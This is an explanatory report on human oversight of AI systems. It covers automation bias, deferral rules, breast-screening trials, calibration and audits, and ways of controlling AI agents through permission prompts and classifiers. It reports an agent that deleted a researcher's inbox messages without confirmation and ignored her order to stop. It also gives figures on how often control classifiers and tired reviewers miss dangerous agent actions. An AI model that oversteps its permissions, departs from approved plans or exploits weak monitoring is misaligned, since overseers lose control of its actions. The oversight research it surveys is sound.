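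Sánchez also reviews a study of colonoscopy in which nineteen experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres began using AI that highlights adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at examinations that the doctors did without AI. In the three months before the AI's introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648.

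The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the study can't show whether the decline lasted. It also didn't directly test whether the doctors caught the AI's mistakes. Still, an endoscopist who finds fewer adenomas without AI will probably also notice fewer of the ones the AI misses. If so, *d* falls as reviewers get used to a system, and a trial run in the system's first week of use will overstate what they contribute.

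### Explanations and delayed advice

Explanations help reduce overreliance on AI only if checking them is easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, where people solved mazes with a fallible AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to verify. Spatola adds that people need a reason to scrutinize the output.

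At the bank, "refused because monthly income is 900" is a useful explanation because the officer can check it against the payslip in seconds. The officer can't tell whether a chart of how 40 factors contributed to the score is right, so the chart isn't a useful explanation. Many explanations of complex models are approximations that other software calculates afterwards. Sánchez warns that these explanations can contradict one another and may increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure even about showing staff the facts behind a score. Doing so might have exposed the fault in Allegheny, or persuaded staff that they needn't look at the original records.

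Delaying the advice has better experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than those who got the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Veterinary radiologists, however, also rejected more good advice when they answered first. Delay is therefore most promising where reviewers have information of their own, as the hotline workers did.

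### Planted errors and smaller caseloads

Reviewers of an accurate system rarely see a mistake, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did. Airports respond by using software to insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and tell the screener afterwards that the weapon was not there.

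A bank could do the same with invented applications that have wrong scores. This would keep officers alert and let the bank estimate *d*. The bank would also need to estimate *f*, using invented applications with correct scores, because officers who expect wrong scores may start to override correct ones. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found some support for the method in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. In their simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, with 24 participants, those who had met failures of the automated adviser during training checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Frequent errors alone are not enough to make people check carefully, since Dratsch's radiologists met errors in 12 of 40 mammograms and mostly accepted them.

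Reviewers with smaller caseloads have more time to check each case. An officer who reviews 1,000 applications in a 40-hour week has 2.4 minutes for each, while one who reviews 100 has 24 minutes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure made people rely more on automated advice, and they list time to inspect the records among the likely reasons for the hotline workers' success. But neither they nor the studies of recruiters and judges compared heavy workloads with light ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Extra time would probably do little for a bail judge who has only the report to read. A bank can reduce caseloads by sending officers only some of the applications, but it then has to decide which ones to send.

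### Accountability and limits on overrides

In a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests making users feel accountable for their own decisions. But accountability can give people a strong reason to avoid a scandal without giving them a reason to be accurate, as it did for bail judges facing competitive elections. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, yet misconduct hardly changed. After the vote, the judges returned to their usual behavior.

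Another option is to let only good reviewers override the algorithm. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit the discretion of managers who make many exceptions, but warn that this could demoralize them and would waste the knowledge of those who judge well. The firm would also need to know which reviewers judge well. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify most of those who did.

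The bank would have the same difficulty judging its officer, who made about 48 overrides in 1,000 cases, 41 per cent of them correct. With so few overrides, an officer whose long-run accuracy is anywhere between about 27 and 55 per cent could get that result by chance, so the bank couldn't be sure that the officer was below the 50 per cent needed to break even. It also wouldn't learn whether the officer was right to overturn an approval, because those applicants never get a loan.

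## How a system decides which cases a person sees

A bank whose officers don't have time to review every application can let a model decide the clear ones and send only the doubtful ones to an officer. Researchers call this deferral. The applications sent to an officer need the officer's approval, but nobody can intervene in the ones the model decides.

Deferral can enable a mediocre reviewer to reduce errors. The officer described earlier raised the number of errors in 1,000 decisions from 50 to 58.5 by reviewing all of them. Suppose the bank sends that officer only the 200 applications on which the model is least certain, and these contain 40 of the model's 50 errors. If the officer still catches 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of the correct answers, 24 errors remain among the 200 and the officer adds about 5. With the 10 errors among the other 800 applications,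 the total is about 39.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for choosing which cases to send comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognize printed characters. Suppose that an error costs 1 and a review costs *c*. If the model's confidence, meaning its estimated probability of being right, is *q*, the expected costs are:

- **Letting the model decide:** 1 − *q*
- **Sending the case to review:** *c*

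Review costs less when 1 − *q* > *c*, so the system should send a case to review when the model's confidence is below 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, which makes the cut-off 80 per cent. The model then decides alone whether it is 88 or 96 per cent confident, so its estimates need to be most accurate near the cut-off. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) has a version of the rule in which the cost of review can vary from case to case. With such a rule, a bank could set a lower cut-off for files that take an officer all morning to review.

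The bank's two kinds of error have different costs, so the range of doubtful cases is lopsided. If lending to a defaulter costs 10,000, refusing a good borrower costs 1,000 and a review costs 500, the bank should lend automatically when the risk of default is below 5 per cent, refuse automatically when it is above 50 per cent, and have an officer read every case in between. A review that cost more than about 909 would never be worthwhile, because the better automatic decision never has a higher expected cost than that.

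Chow's rule assumes that the reviewer is always right and that the model's probabilities are exact, but neither is usually true. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns against using the rule when the probabilities are only estimates from data. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites findings that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Nearly every model estimates its probabilities from data, so the rule is best used as a starting point and checked against results.

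### When the reviewer can be wrong

If reviewers make mistakes, the system has to compare the machine's chance of error with the person's. Suppose the model has a 12 per cent chance of being wrong about an application, the officer has an 8 per cent chance, and the system counts the burden of a review as equivalent to a 2 per cent chance of error. The total for deferring to the officer is then 8 + 2 = 10, which is less than 12, so the officer should decide. If the burden of the review were 5, the total would be 13 and the model should decide.

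Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this approach "learning to defer". They proved that it reduces to the older method if the reviewer is equally reliable on every case, because the reviewer's error rate can simply be added to the cost of review. The two methods give different answers when the reviewer is better at some cases than others:

| Applicant | Model's chance of error | Officer's chance of error | Officer's error plus review cost of 2% | Who should decide |
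|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing salaried job | 5% | 8% | 10% | Model |
| Freelance income | 12% | 8% | 10% | Officer |
| Income from abroad | 30% | 35% | 37% | Model |

With a review cost of 2 per cent, Chow's rule would send all three applications to the officer, because the model is less than 98 per cent confident about each. The model is least certain about the applicant with income from abroad, but the officer would do even worse on that application, so the model should decide it. Madras and colleagues likewise argue that a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment should still decide those cases if the doctor is worse at them.

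They tested the method on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using simulated reviewers. In one test, they reversed 30 per cent of the simulated reviewer's answers about younger defendants, which made the reviewer less accurate overall than the model. The system learned to send the reviewer more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and the best combinations of model and reviewer were more accurate than either alone. This shows that the method can detect where a reviewer is less accurate, but it is little evidence of how the method would work with real judges, because the simulated reviewer knew whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime, which is part of what the model was predicting.

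Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that training the model first and deciding later which cases to send to a person can give worse results than doing both together. Suppose the bank's model is simple and its officers are excellent at judging freelancers. A model trained on all applicants may be inaccurate for both freelancers and salaried applicants. The bank would do better to train the model to judge salaried applicants well and leave freelancers to the officers. Mozannar and Sontag's method trains the model and the rule for deferring together by adding "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and rewarding that answer when the expert was right. They tested it on images, offensive posts and chest X-rays, though the experts in the X-ray test were synthetic.

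To use either method, a bank needs examples of its officers' decisions on files where it knows the right answer. It has few such examples for refused applicants. The examples also go out of date when officers leave or improve, a problem that *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses.

### Two breast-screening studies

European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans needed a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each scan with a score of 10. The radiologists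 could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 or more, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas, but only after reading the scan without them.

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers with 44.2 per cent fewer readings (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening...*). They recalled slightly more women for further tests, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised seven more false alarms (772 against 765). Sánchez notes that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller increase in detection that narrowly missed statistical significance.

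Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading...*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which is a range from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, and the whole range was below that limit. Because the range includes both falls and rises, the result doesn't show that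 the AI-supported procedure reduced interval cancers.

Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the reading procedure probably caused the extra detection. But the trial can't separate the effects of the scores and the marks, and it used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in a country with low recall rates. It also tested only a limited form of deferral, because the score determined how many radiologists read a scan and at least one read every scan.

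PRAIM, a German study, was larger but not randomized. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed screenings of 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. Two radiologists still read every scan. The software marked the least suspicious 56.7 per cent of scans as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5 per cent, a safety net alerted radiologists only if they had judged the scan to be clear. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

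| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, standard | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 (adjusted) | 5.7 (adjusted) |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 (adjusted) | 38.3 (adjusted) |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | At least two per woman | At least two per woman |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

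The PRAIM figures depend on a statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI software for scans marked "normal" and then switched to other software for the rest, so the two groups contained different mixes of scans, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. Before the adjustment, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the other group, but afterwards the AI group's rate was slightly lower. Several alternative analyses gave similar adjusted results. The study is still weaker evidence than MASAI that the AI caused the improvement, and some of its authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the software. However, it included many more radiologists than MASAI and covered five makes of machine.

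Radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on scans marked "normal" and 67 seconds on the others, but the study did not measure a reduction in workload directly. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" scans, readings would have fallen by 56.7 per cent and recalls by 15 per cent, while detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than with standard reading. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans just as well if they no longer saw the easy ones.

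### Where deferral fails

A system that defers only uncertain cases gives people no chance to correct a confident error. In the PRAIM breast-screening study, radiologists still read the scans that the software marked "normal", and they found cancer in 45 of them. If the software had cleared those scans on its own, the women would have been told that their scans were normal, and would probably have learned of the cancer only when symptoms appeared or at a later screening.

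The model's confidence can also become misleading when the population changes. If the bank trained its model in good years, its confidence may still be 95 per cent for applicants whose employers are about to close. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a milder case. Researchers ran Google's mammography system on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites without affecting patients' care, and had to reset the threshold because the live data differed from the earlier data. In MASAI, the supplier had set the software to give about a tenth of scans the top score, but Hernström and colleagues report that only 7.2 per cent received it.

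A change in the other direction can overload the reviewers. If a recession makes the model unsure about 400 applications a week instead of 200, the officer has half as long for each. Each extra case takes time from the others, so a review really costs more in a busy week than in a quiet one, even if the bank uses the same *c* all year. The bank can instead send a fixed number of cases, starting with those the model is least certain about, but then the model alone decides more of the doubtful cases when they are most common. Some researchers try to control the workload during training, as in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025).

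Reviewers who see only hard cases are also likely to make more mistakes than their past record suggests. In the bank's example, the reduction to 39 errors assumes that the officer still overrides only 3 per cent of correct answers, but doubtful files are harder for officers too. If the officer overrode more than 10 per cent of the correct answers among those 200 applications, the review would again add more errors than it removed. The bank therefore needs to know how the officer performs on the cases it sends, rather than on average over all applications. Officers who never handle ordinary files may also lose skill.

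Concentrating the difficult cases has an advantage, however, because cancers are more common among high-risk scans and so easier to notice. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores partly for this reason, hoping to reduce missed cancers among high-risk scans and false alarms among the others. The radiologists did not simply follow the software. They had instructions to recall women in the highest-risk 1 per cent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them.

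### Calibration

Deferral, like a loan threshold, depends on calibration. To check calibration, a bank can group past decisions by the model's confidence and count how many in each group were correct. Suppose the model made 1,000 decisions with 95 per cent confidence and got 880 right, when it should have got about 950. If the cut-off for review is 90 per cent, the model decided all 1,000 alone, though an officer should have seen them because its accuracy was only 88 per cent.

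Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks they tested were often overconfident, and that a simple correction, temperature scaling, worked well. For a yes-or-no decision, it divides the logarithm of the odds by a number *T*, chosen to fit cases with known answers. A confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. With *T* = 1.5, the odds become 19^(1/1.5), or about 7.1 to 1, and the confidence falls to 88 per cent. That is below the bank's cut-off of 90 per cent, so those cases would then go to an officer.

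The correction doesn't change the order of the cases, so an error made with more confidence than most correct answers will still be among the last cases an officer sees. Calibration also holds only on average. A model that is right about 870 of 900 salaried applicants and 80 of 100 freelancers is right 95 per cent of the time overall, but a freelancer's chance of a wrong answer is one in five. The bank would find this only by checking the groups separately. It would also have to repeat the check as the population changed, using outcomes that may take years to arrive.

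### Random audits

To find confident errors, people have to review some of the cases the model decided alone. If the bank picks these at random, each has the same chance of review, however confident the model was. In the example above, the model made 10 errors in the 800 applications it decided without an officer. An auditor who spotted every error in a random sample of 100 would find one or two on average, and would have about a one-in-four chance of finding none. A single clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the model makes few errors, but a year of monthly audits would give a useful estimate of its error rate.

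Rare errors require much larger audits. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans that the AI had marked "normal", or 0.17 per 1,000. At that rate, a random audit of 10,000 such scans would find fewer than two cancers on average. The true rate was probably higher, because the radiologists may have missed some cancers too. They found 0.23 per 1,000 among "normal" scans when neither radiologist used the AI software and 0.13 when at least one did. Automation bias could explain the difference, but so could chance or differences between the radiologists.

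An audit also depends on whether the auditor can find out the correct answer. A second officer who reads the same misleading file may agree with the model, and a radiologist may overlook the same faint tumour that the model missed. Screening programmes can follow women up for interval cancers, as MASAI did. To learn whether the model wrongly refuses applicants, a bank would have to lend to a few of those it would have refused, chosen at random, and accept the losses.

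The bank can mix the audited files with the deferred ones without marking which are which. Officers would then keep seeing ordinary applications, and the bank would learn how well officers judge those applications. It needs that information to decide which cases to defer.

### Language models

Researchers have recently applied the logic of Chow's rule to language models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model always does best by guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right, which is Chow's rule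 with *c* = 0.25.

A reliable measure of confidence is harder to get from a language model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's confidence on a multiple-choice test closely matched its accuracy after initial training, but much less closely after the further training that made it a better assistant. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong, Hu and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and found that the models tended to overstate it. Both studies tested older models, so a bank would need to test the one it uses.

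Another method is to ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped the answers by meaning and treated wide disagreement as a sign of error. When uncertainty is high, some systems pass the question to another model instead of a person. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a framework that uses learning to defer to allocate questions this way.

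A bank that uses a language model to apply its policy on temporary hardship could run each file through the model five times and send an officer the files with conflicting answers. This would catch many cases where the answer depends on chance. But if the model applies the same wrong definition of "temporary" every time, all five answers will match, and the file will reach the officer only if a random audit selects it.

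## How people control AI agents that take many actions

An officer who reviews a doubtful loan application makes one decision. If the bank gives the same file to an AI agent, the agent may look up the employer, email the applicant for a missing payslip, correct the record, send a letter and pay out the money. The officer could approve each of these actions, approve a plan for all of them, or step in only when something looks wrong. The officer is likely to catch many more mistakes under some of these arrangements than under others.

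### From one decision to a chain of actions

An agent works in a loop of planning a step, acting, observing the result and planning again, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Since each result can change the next step, nobody can list all the actions beforehand. The software around the model can include checkpoints where the agent waits for a person's approval.

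If the bank's agent takes 40 actions on each application and handles 25 applications a day, an officer who approved every action would face 1,000 prompts, with less than 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. An officer who reviewed only the 25 finished cases would have about 19 minutes for each, but would find some mistakes too late to undo. The bank can delete a draft letter or restore an old record, but it can't unsend an email and may never recover a payment.

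An action that looks harmless can also be part of a harmful chain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an agent's action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, the bank's agent might save a spreadsheet of applicants' incomes in a shared folder, and an hour later give an outside property valuer access to that folder so that he can read one report. An officer might reasonably approve either action on its own, but together they let the valuer see every applicant's income.

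### Six settings

Designers can give people control over an agent in at least six ways:

| Setting | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Answers yes or no at every step | The agent waits | Many prompts and little time for each |
| Approval of a plan | Reviews the intended steps before work starts | The agent waits | The agent may depart from the plan |
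| List of allowed actions | Names permitted actions in advance | Listed actions go ahead | A broad entry can cover harmful actions |
| Closed test environment, or sandbox | Decides what the agent can reach | The agent acts freely inside | Real work often needs outside access |
| Automatic checking | Chooses or accepts a policy for a second model to apply | The second model allows or blocks each action | The person may never see its mistakes |
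| Interruption | Watches and stops the agent | The agent carries on | The person may notice too late |

A product can offer several levels of human control. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes scientific computing software that lets the user choose among three. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the scientist makes them. At "approve", the agent can read logs and edit the project's files freely, but it needs the scientist's approval to submit a computing job or change anything outside the project. This lets the scientist focus on actions with effects beyond the project. At "autopilot", the agent acts without confirmation.

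A gate can also let the person do more than accept or refuse an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Amazon's service for building agents offers both a simple confirmation and a "return of control", in which the person can change the details of an action before it runs. With a return of control, the bank's officer could correct a payment of the wrong amount instead of only blocking it. Cheng and Cheng add that designers must decide when to ask, whom to ask, what kind of answer to request and which channel to use. A large payment might go to a manager by text message, while a question about a letter's wording might go to a clerk by email.

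An agent may act without approval even when told to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without doing so and did not stop when she told it to. A gate in the surrounding software would have blocked the deletions until she approved them.

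### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five roles for the user, based on what the agent leaves them to do. It illustrates all five with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Role | What happens in the example | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports on request | The whole course of the work |
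| Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, gives it the reading and keeps the data analysis | Any part of the work, including the agent's share |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks which topics to explore further | Feedback, pauses and requests for changes, but no direct takeover |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or confirmation of the report's format | Answers to the agent's requests, and a choice in advance of which actions need approval |
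| Observer | The agent produces the entire report | An emergency off-switch |

The model, tools and computer are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. They propose measuring autonomy by running the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adding human involvement until the agent reaches a pass mark. The least involvement needed to pass determines the level. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risks of companies' own agents, has since adopted the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

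The approver's role is the hardest to assess from its name, because the approver is involved only in actions that need approval and the agent does everything else alone. The role could cover half the work or just the entry of a single password. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not reliably recognize which actions are consequential enough to need approval. They also leave open how to keep approvers from approving actions without reviewing them.

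### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission prompts after seeing too many. The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the agent's prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 per cent.

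Like the high acceptance rate in VioGén, these rates alone don't show carelessness, since most of the commands may have been safe. The steps users took to avoid the prompts are more informative. Anthropic reports that about half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules to let some commands run without asking, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Users seem to avoid checks more as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, citing an earlier Anthropic study, says that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share passed 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

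Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may therefore have controlled the agent differently, approving fewer steps but watching for trouble. The number of interruptions doesn't show how many came in time.

Prompts are also hard to judge when they describe a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt might include the name of a script but not explain what the script would do. The reports can't show how often prompts prevented damage, because people rarely report damage that was avoided.

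### People against a classifier

To address approval fatigue, Anthropic offers "auto mode", in which a second AI model, used as a classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. Actions that only read information don't need its permission. For riskier actions, a quick filter looks for possible danger, and the model reasons at more length about whatever the filter flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

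Anthropic's March account reports a test of the classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work. The quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless actions, but the second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent. The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent.

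For the August comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

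The share of dangerous commands that the testers stopped also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier stopped about the same share throughout.

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have made little difference. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so the total refused would have risen from 937 to 943. A second check is most useful when it catches things the first misses, which these testers rarely did.

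This result calls for caution, partly because Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran the study, although the research company recorded the testers' answers. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose files the agent could delete. The article also reports how many dangerous commands each side stopped, but not how many safe ones each side refused (*d* but not *f* in the earlier review formula). A classifier that blocked everything would therefore score 100 per cent. The low rate of false alarms in March makes it unlikely that indiscriminate blocking explains the result, but that rate came from different data.

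False alarms can reduce safety as well as inconvenience users. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users who face repeated wrongful refusals may turn off the protection or grant the agent broader permissions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, perhaps keeping manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if an attentive expert does better than a typical tester, which the study didn't examine.

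### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich, tested an earlier version of auto mode on much harder material. The researchers wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as asking the agent to cancel an old computing job without saying which one. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions that followed (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (about 20 per cent). The agent completed 32.8 per cent of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7 per cent with no permission checks.

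Ji and colleagues say that their 81 per cent isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. The test includes ambiguous requests, where a person should have an advantage because the user knows which job she meant and the classifier has to infer it. The test had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether she would notice the wrong job in a prompt.

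Yan tested 113 people, none with a professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and another had help from a model that reviewed actions automatically. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

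About 40 per cent of the excessive actions went through when people approved each action, 46 per cent with automatic review and 60 per cent with the rules. The first two figures are too close to establish that either method was better. These participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, but the tasks were very different, and the participants had only 18 prompts, which were plainly worded and about everyday matters.

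The rules failed because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which meant they had to decide later. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but this did not make these users more careful. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got past it, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. His position is fair on the evidence so far, because the classifier outperformed tired or indifferent reviewers in one company's test, and nobody has shown that it outperforms attentive ones.

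### Asking less often

If reviewers tire, a system that asks them more questions can be less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) bases this conclusion on a model of reviewer fatigue, not on tests with people. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's figures, suppose an agent takes 500 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a reviewer stops 17 per cent of the dangerous ones among the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent after that. If the agent asks about every action, the reviewer will stop an average of 0.6 dangerous ones. If it asks only about the 25 that look riskiest, and these include six of the ten dangerous actions, the reviewer will still stop only about one, but will have 20 times as long for each prompt.

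*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft, in a response to a US government consultation, argued that people should review only high-impact or uncertain actions. As with any deferral, people won't see actions that the agent or classifier wrongly judges to be low-impact and certain.

Asking users to approve a whole plan is another way to reduce the number of approval requests. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge than an isolated command because it shows the purpose and order of the work before anything irreversible has happened. The higher rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but it is little evidence of whether they spot dangerous ones, since a user may reject a plan simply because she prefers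 another approach.

A good plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. The bank could reduce this risk by having ordinary software compare each action with the approved plan and pause the agent when the two differ.

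People who review an agent's work only at the end can miss faults, because finished work can look right when it isn't. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a fault that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily caught the faults that made the checks fail, but often missed the undetected ones while feeling highly confident. Many had checked the code, but in general ways that couldn't have revealed the fault, and some misread evidence of it.

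Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other AI users and heard that people can stay busy without evaluating anything, for instance by replying "yes" or "this did not work, fix this". A record of many prompts and replies is therefore poor evidence of careful review. The experiment suggests that designers should make silent faults visible where they can. At the bank, an automatic check that the payment matches the approved loan would help more than a reminder to read carefully.

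### Whether approving wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues agree that constant prompts fail, but they blame the way companies design and deploy agents. To catch an agent's mistake, a person has to understand the work, follow what the agent is doing and stay sceptical. The agent takes over the work that kept those abilities in practice, produces more material than anyone can follow, and asks for approvals so routine that people learn to give them automatically. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". (The next section covers measurements of lost skill.) They also object that descriptions of the user's changing role leave out the mental effort each role demands. An approver, for example, has to remember the plan, the agent's earlier actions and its current state, and judge each request as an expert would.

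They fear this could become a cycle. If developers count approvals as success when training an agent, a tired user's approval rewards whatever prompted it, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim. They don't show that this has happened. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may mean a system can safely automate them. The same concern applies here, because when reviewers stop only 5 per cent of dangerous commands, repeated approval is very weak evidence of safety.

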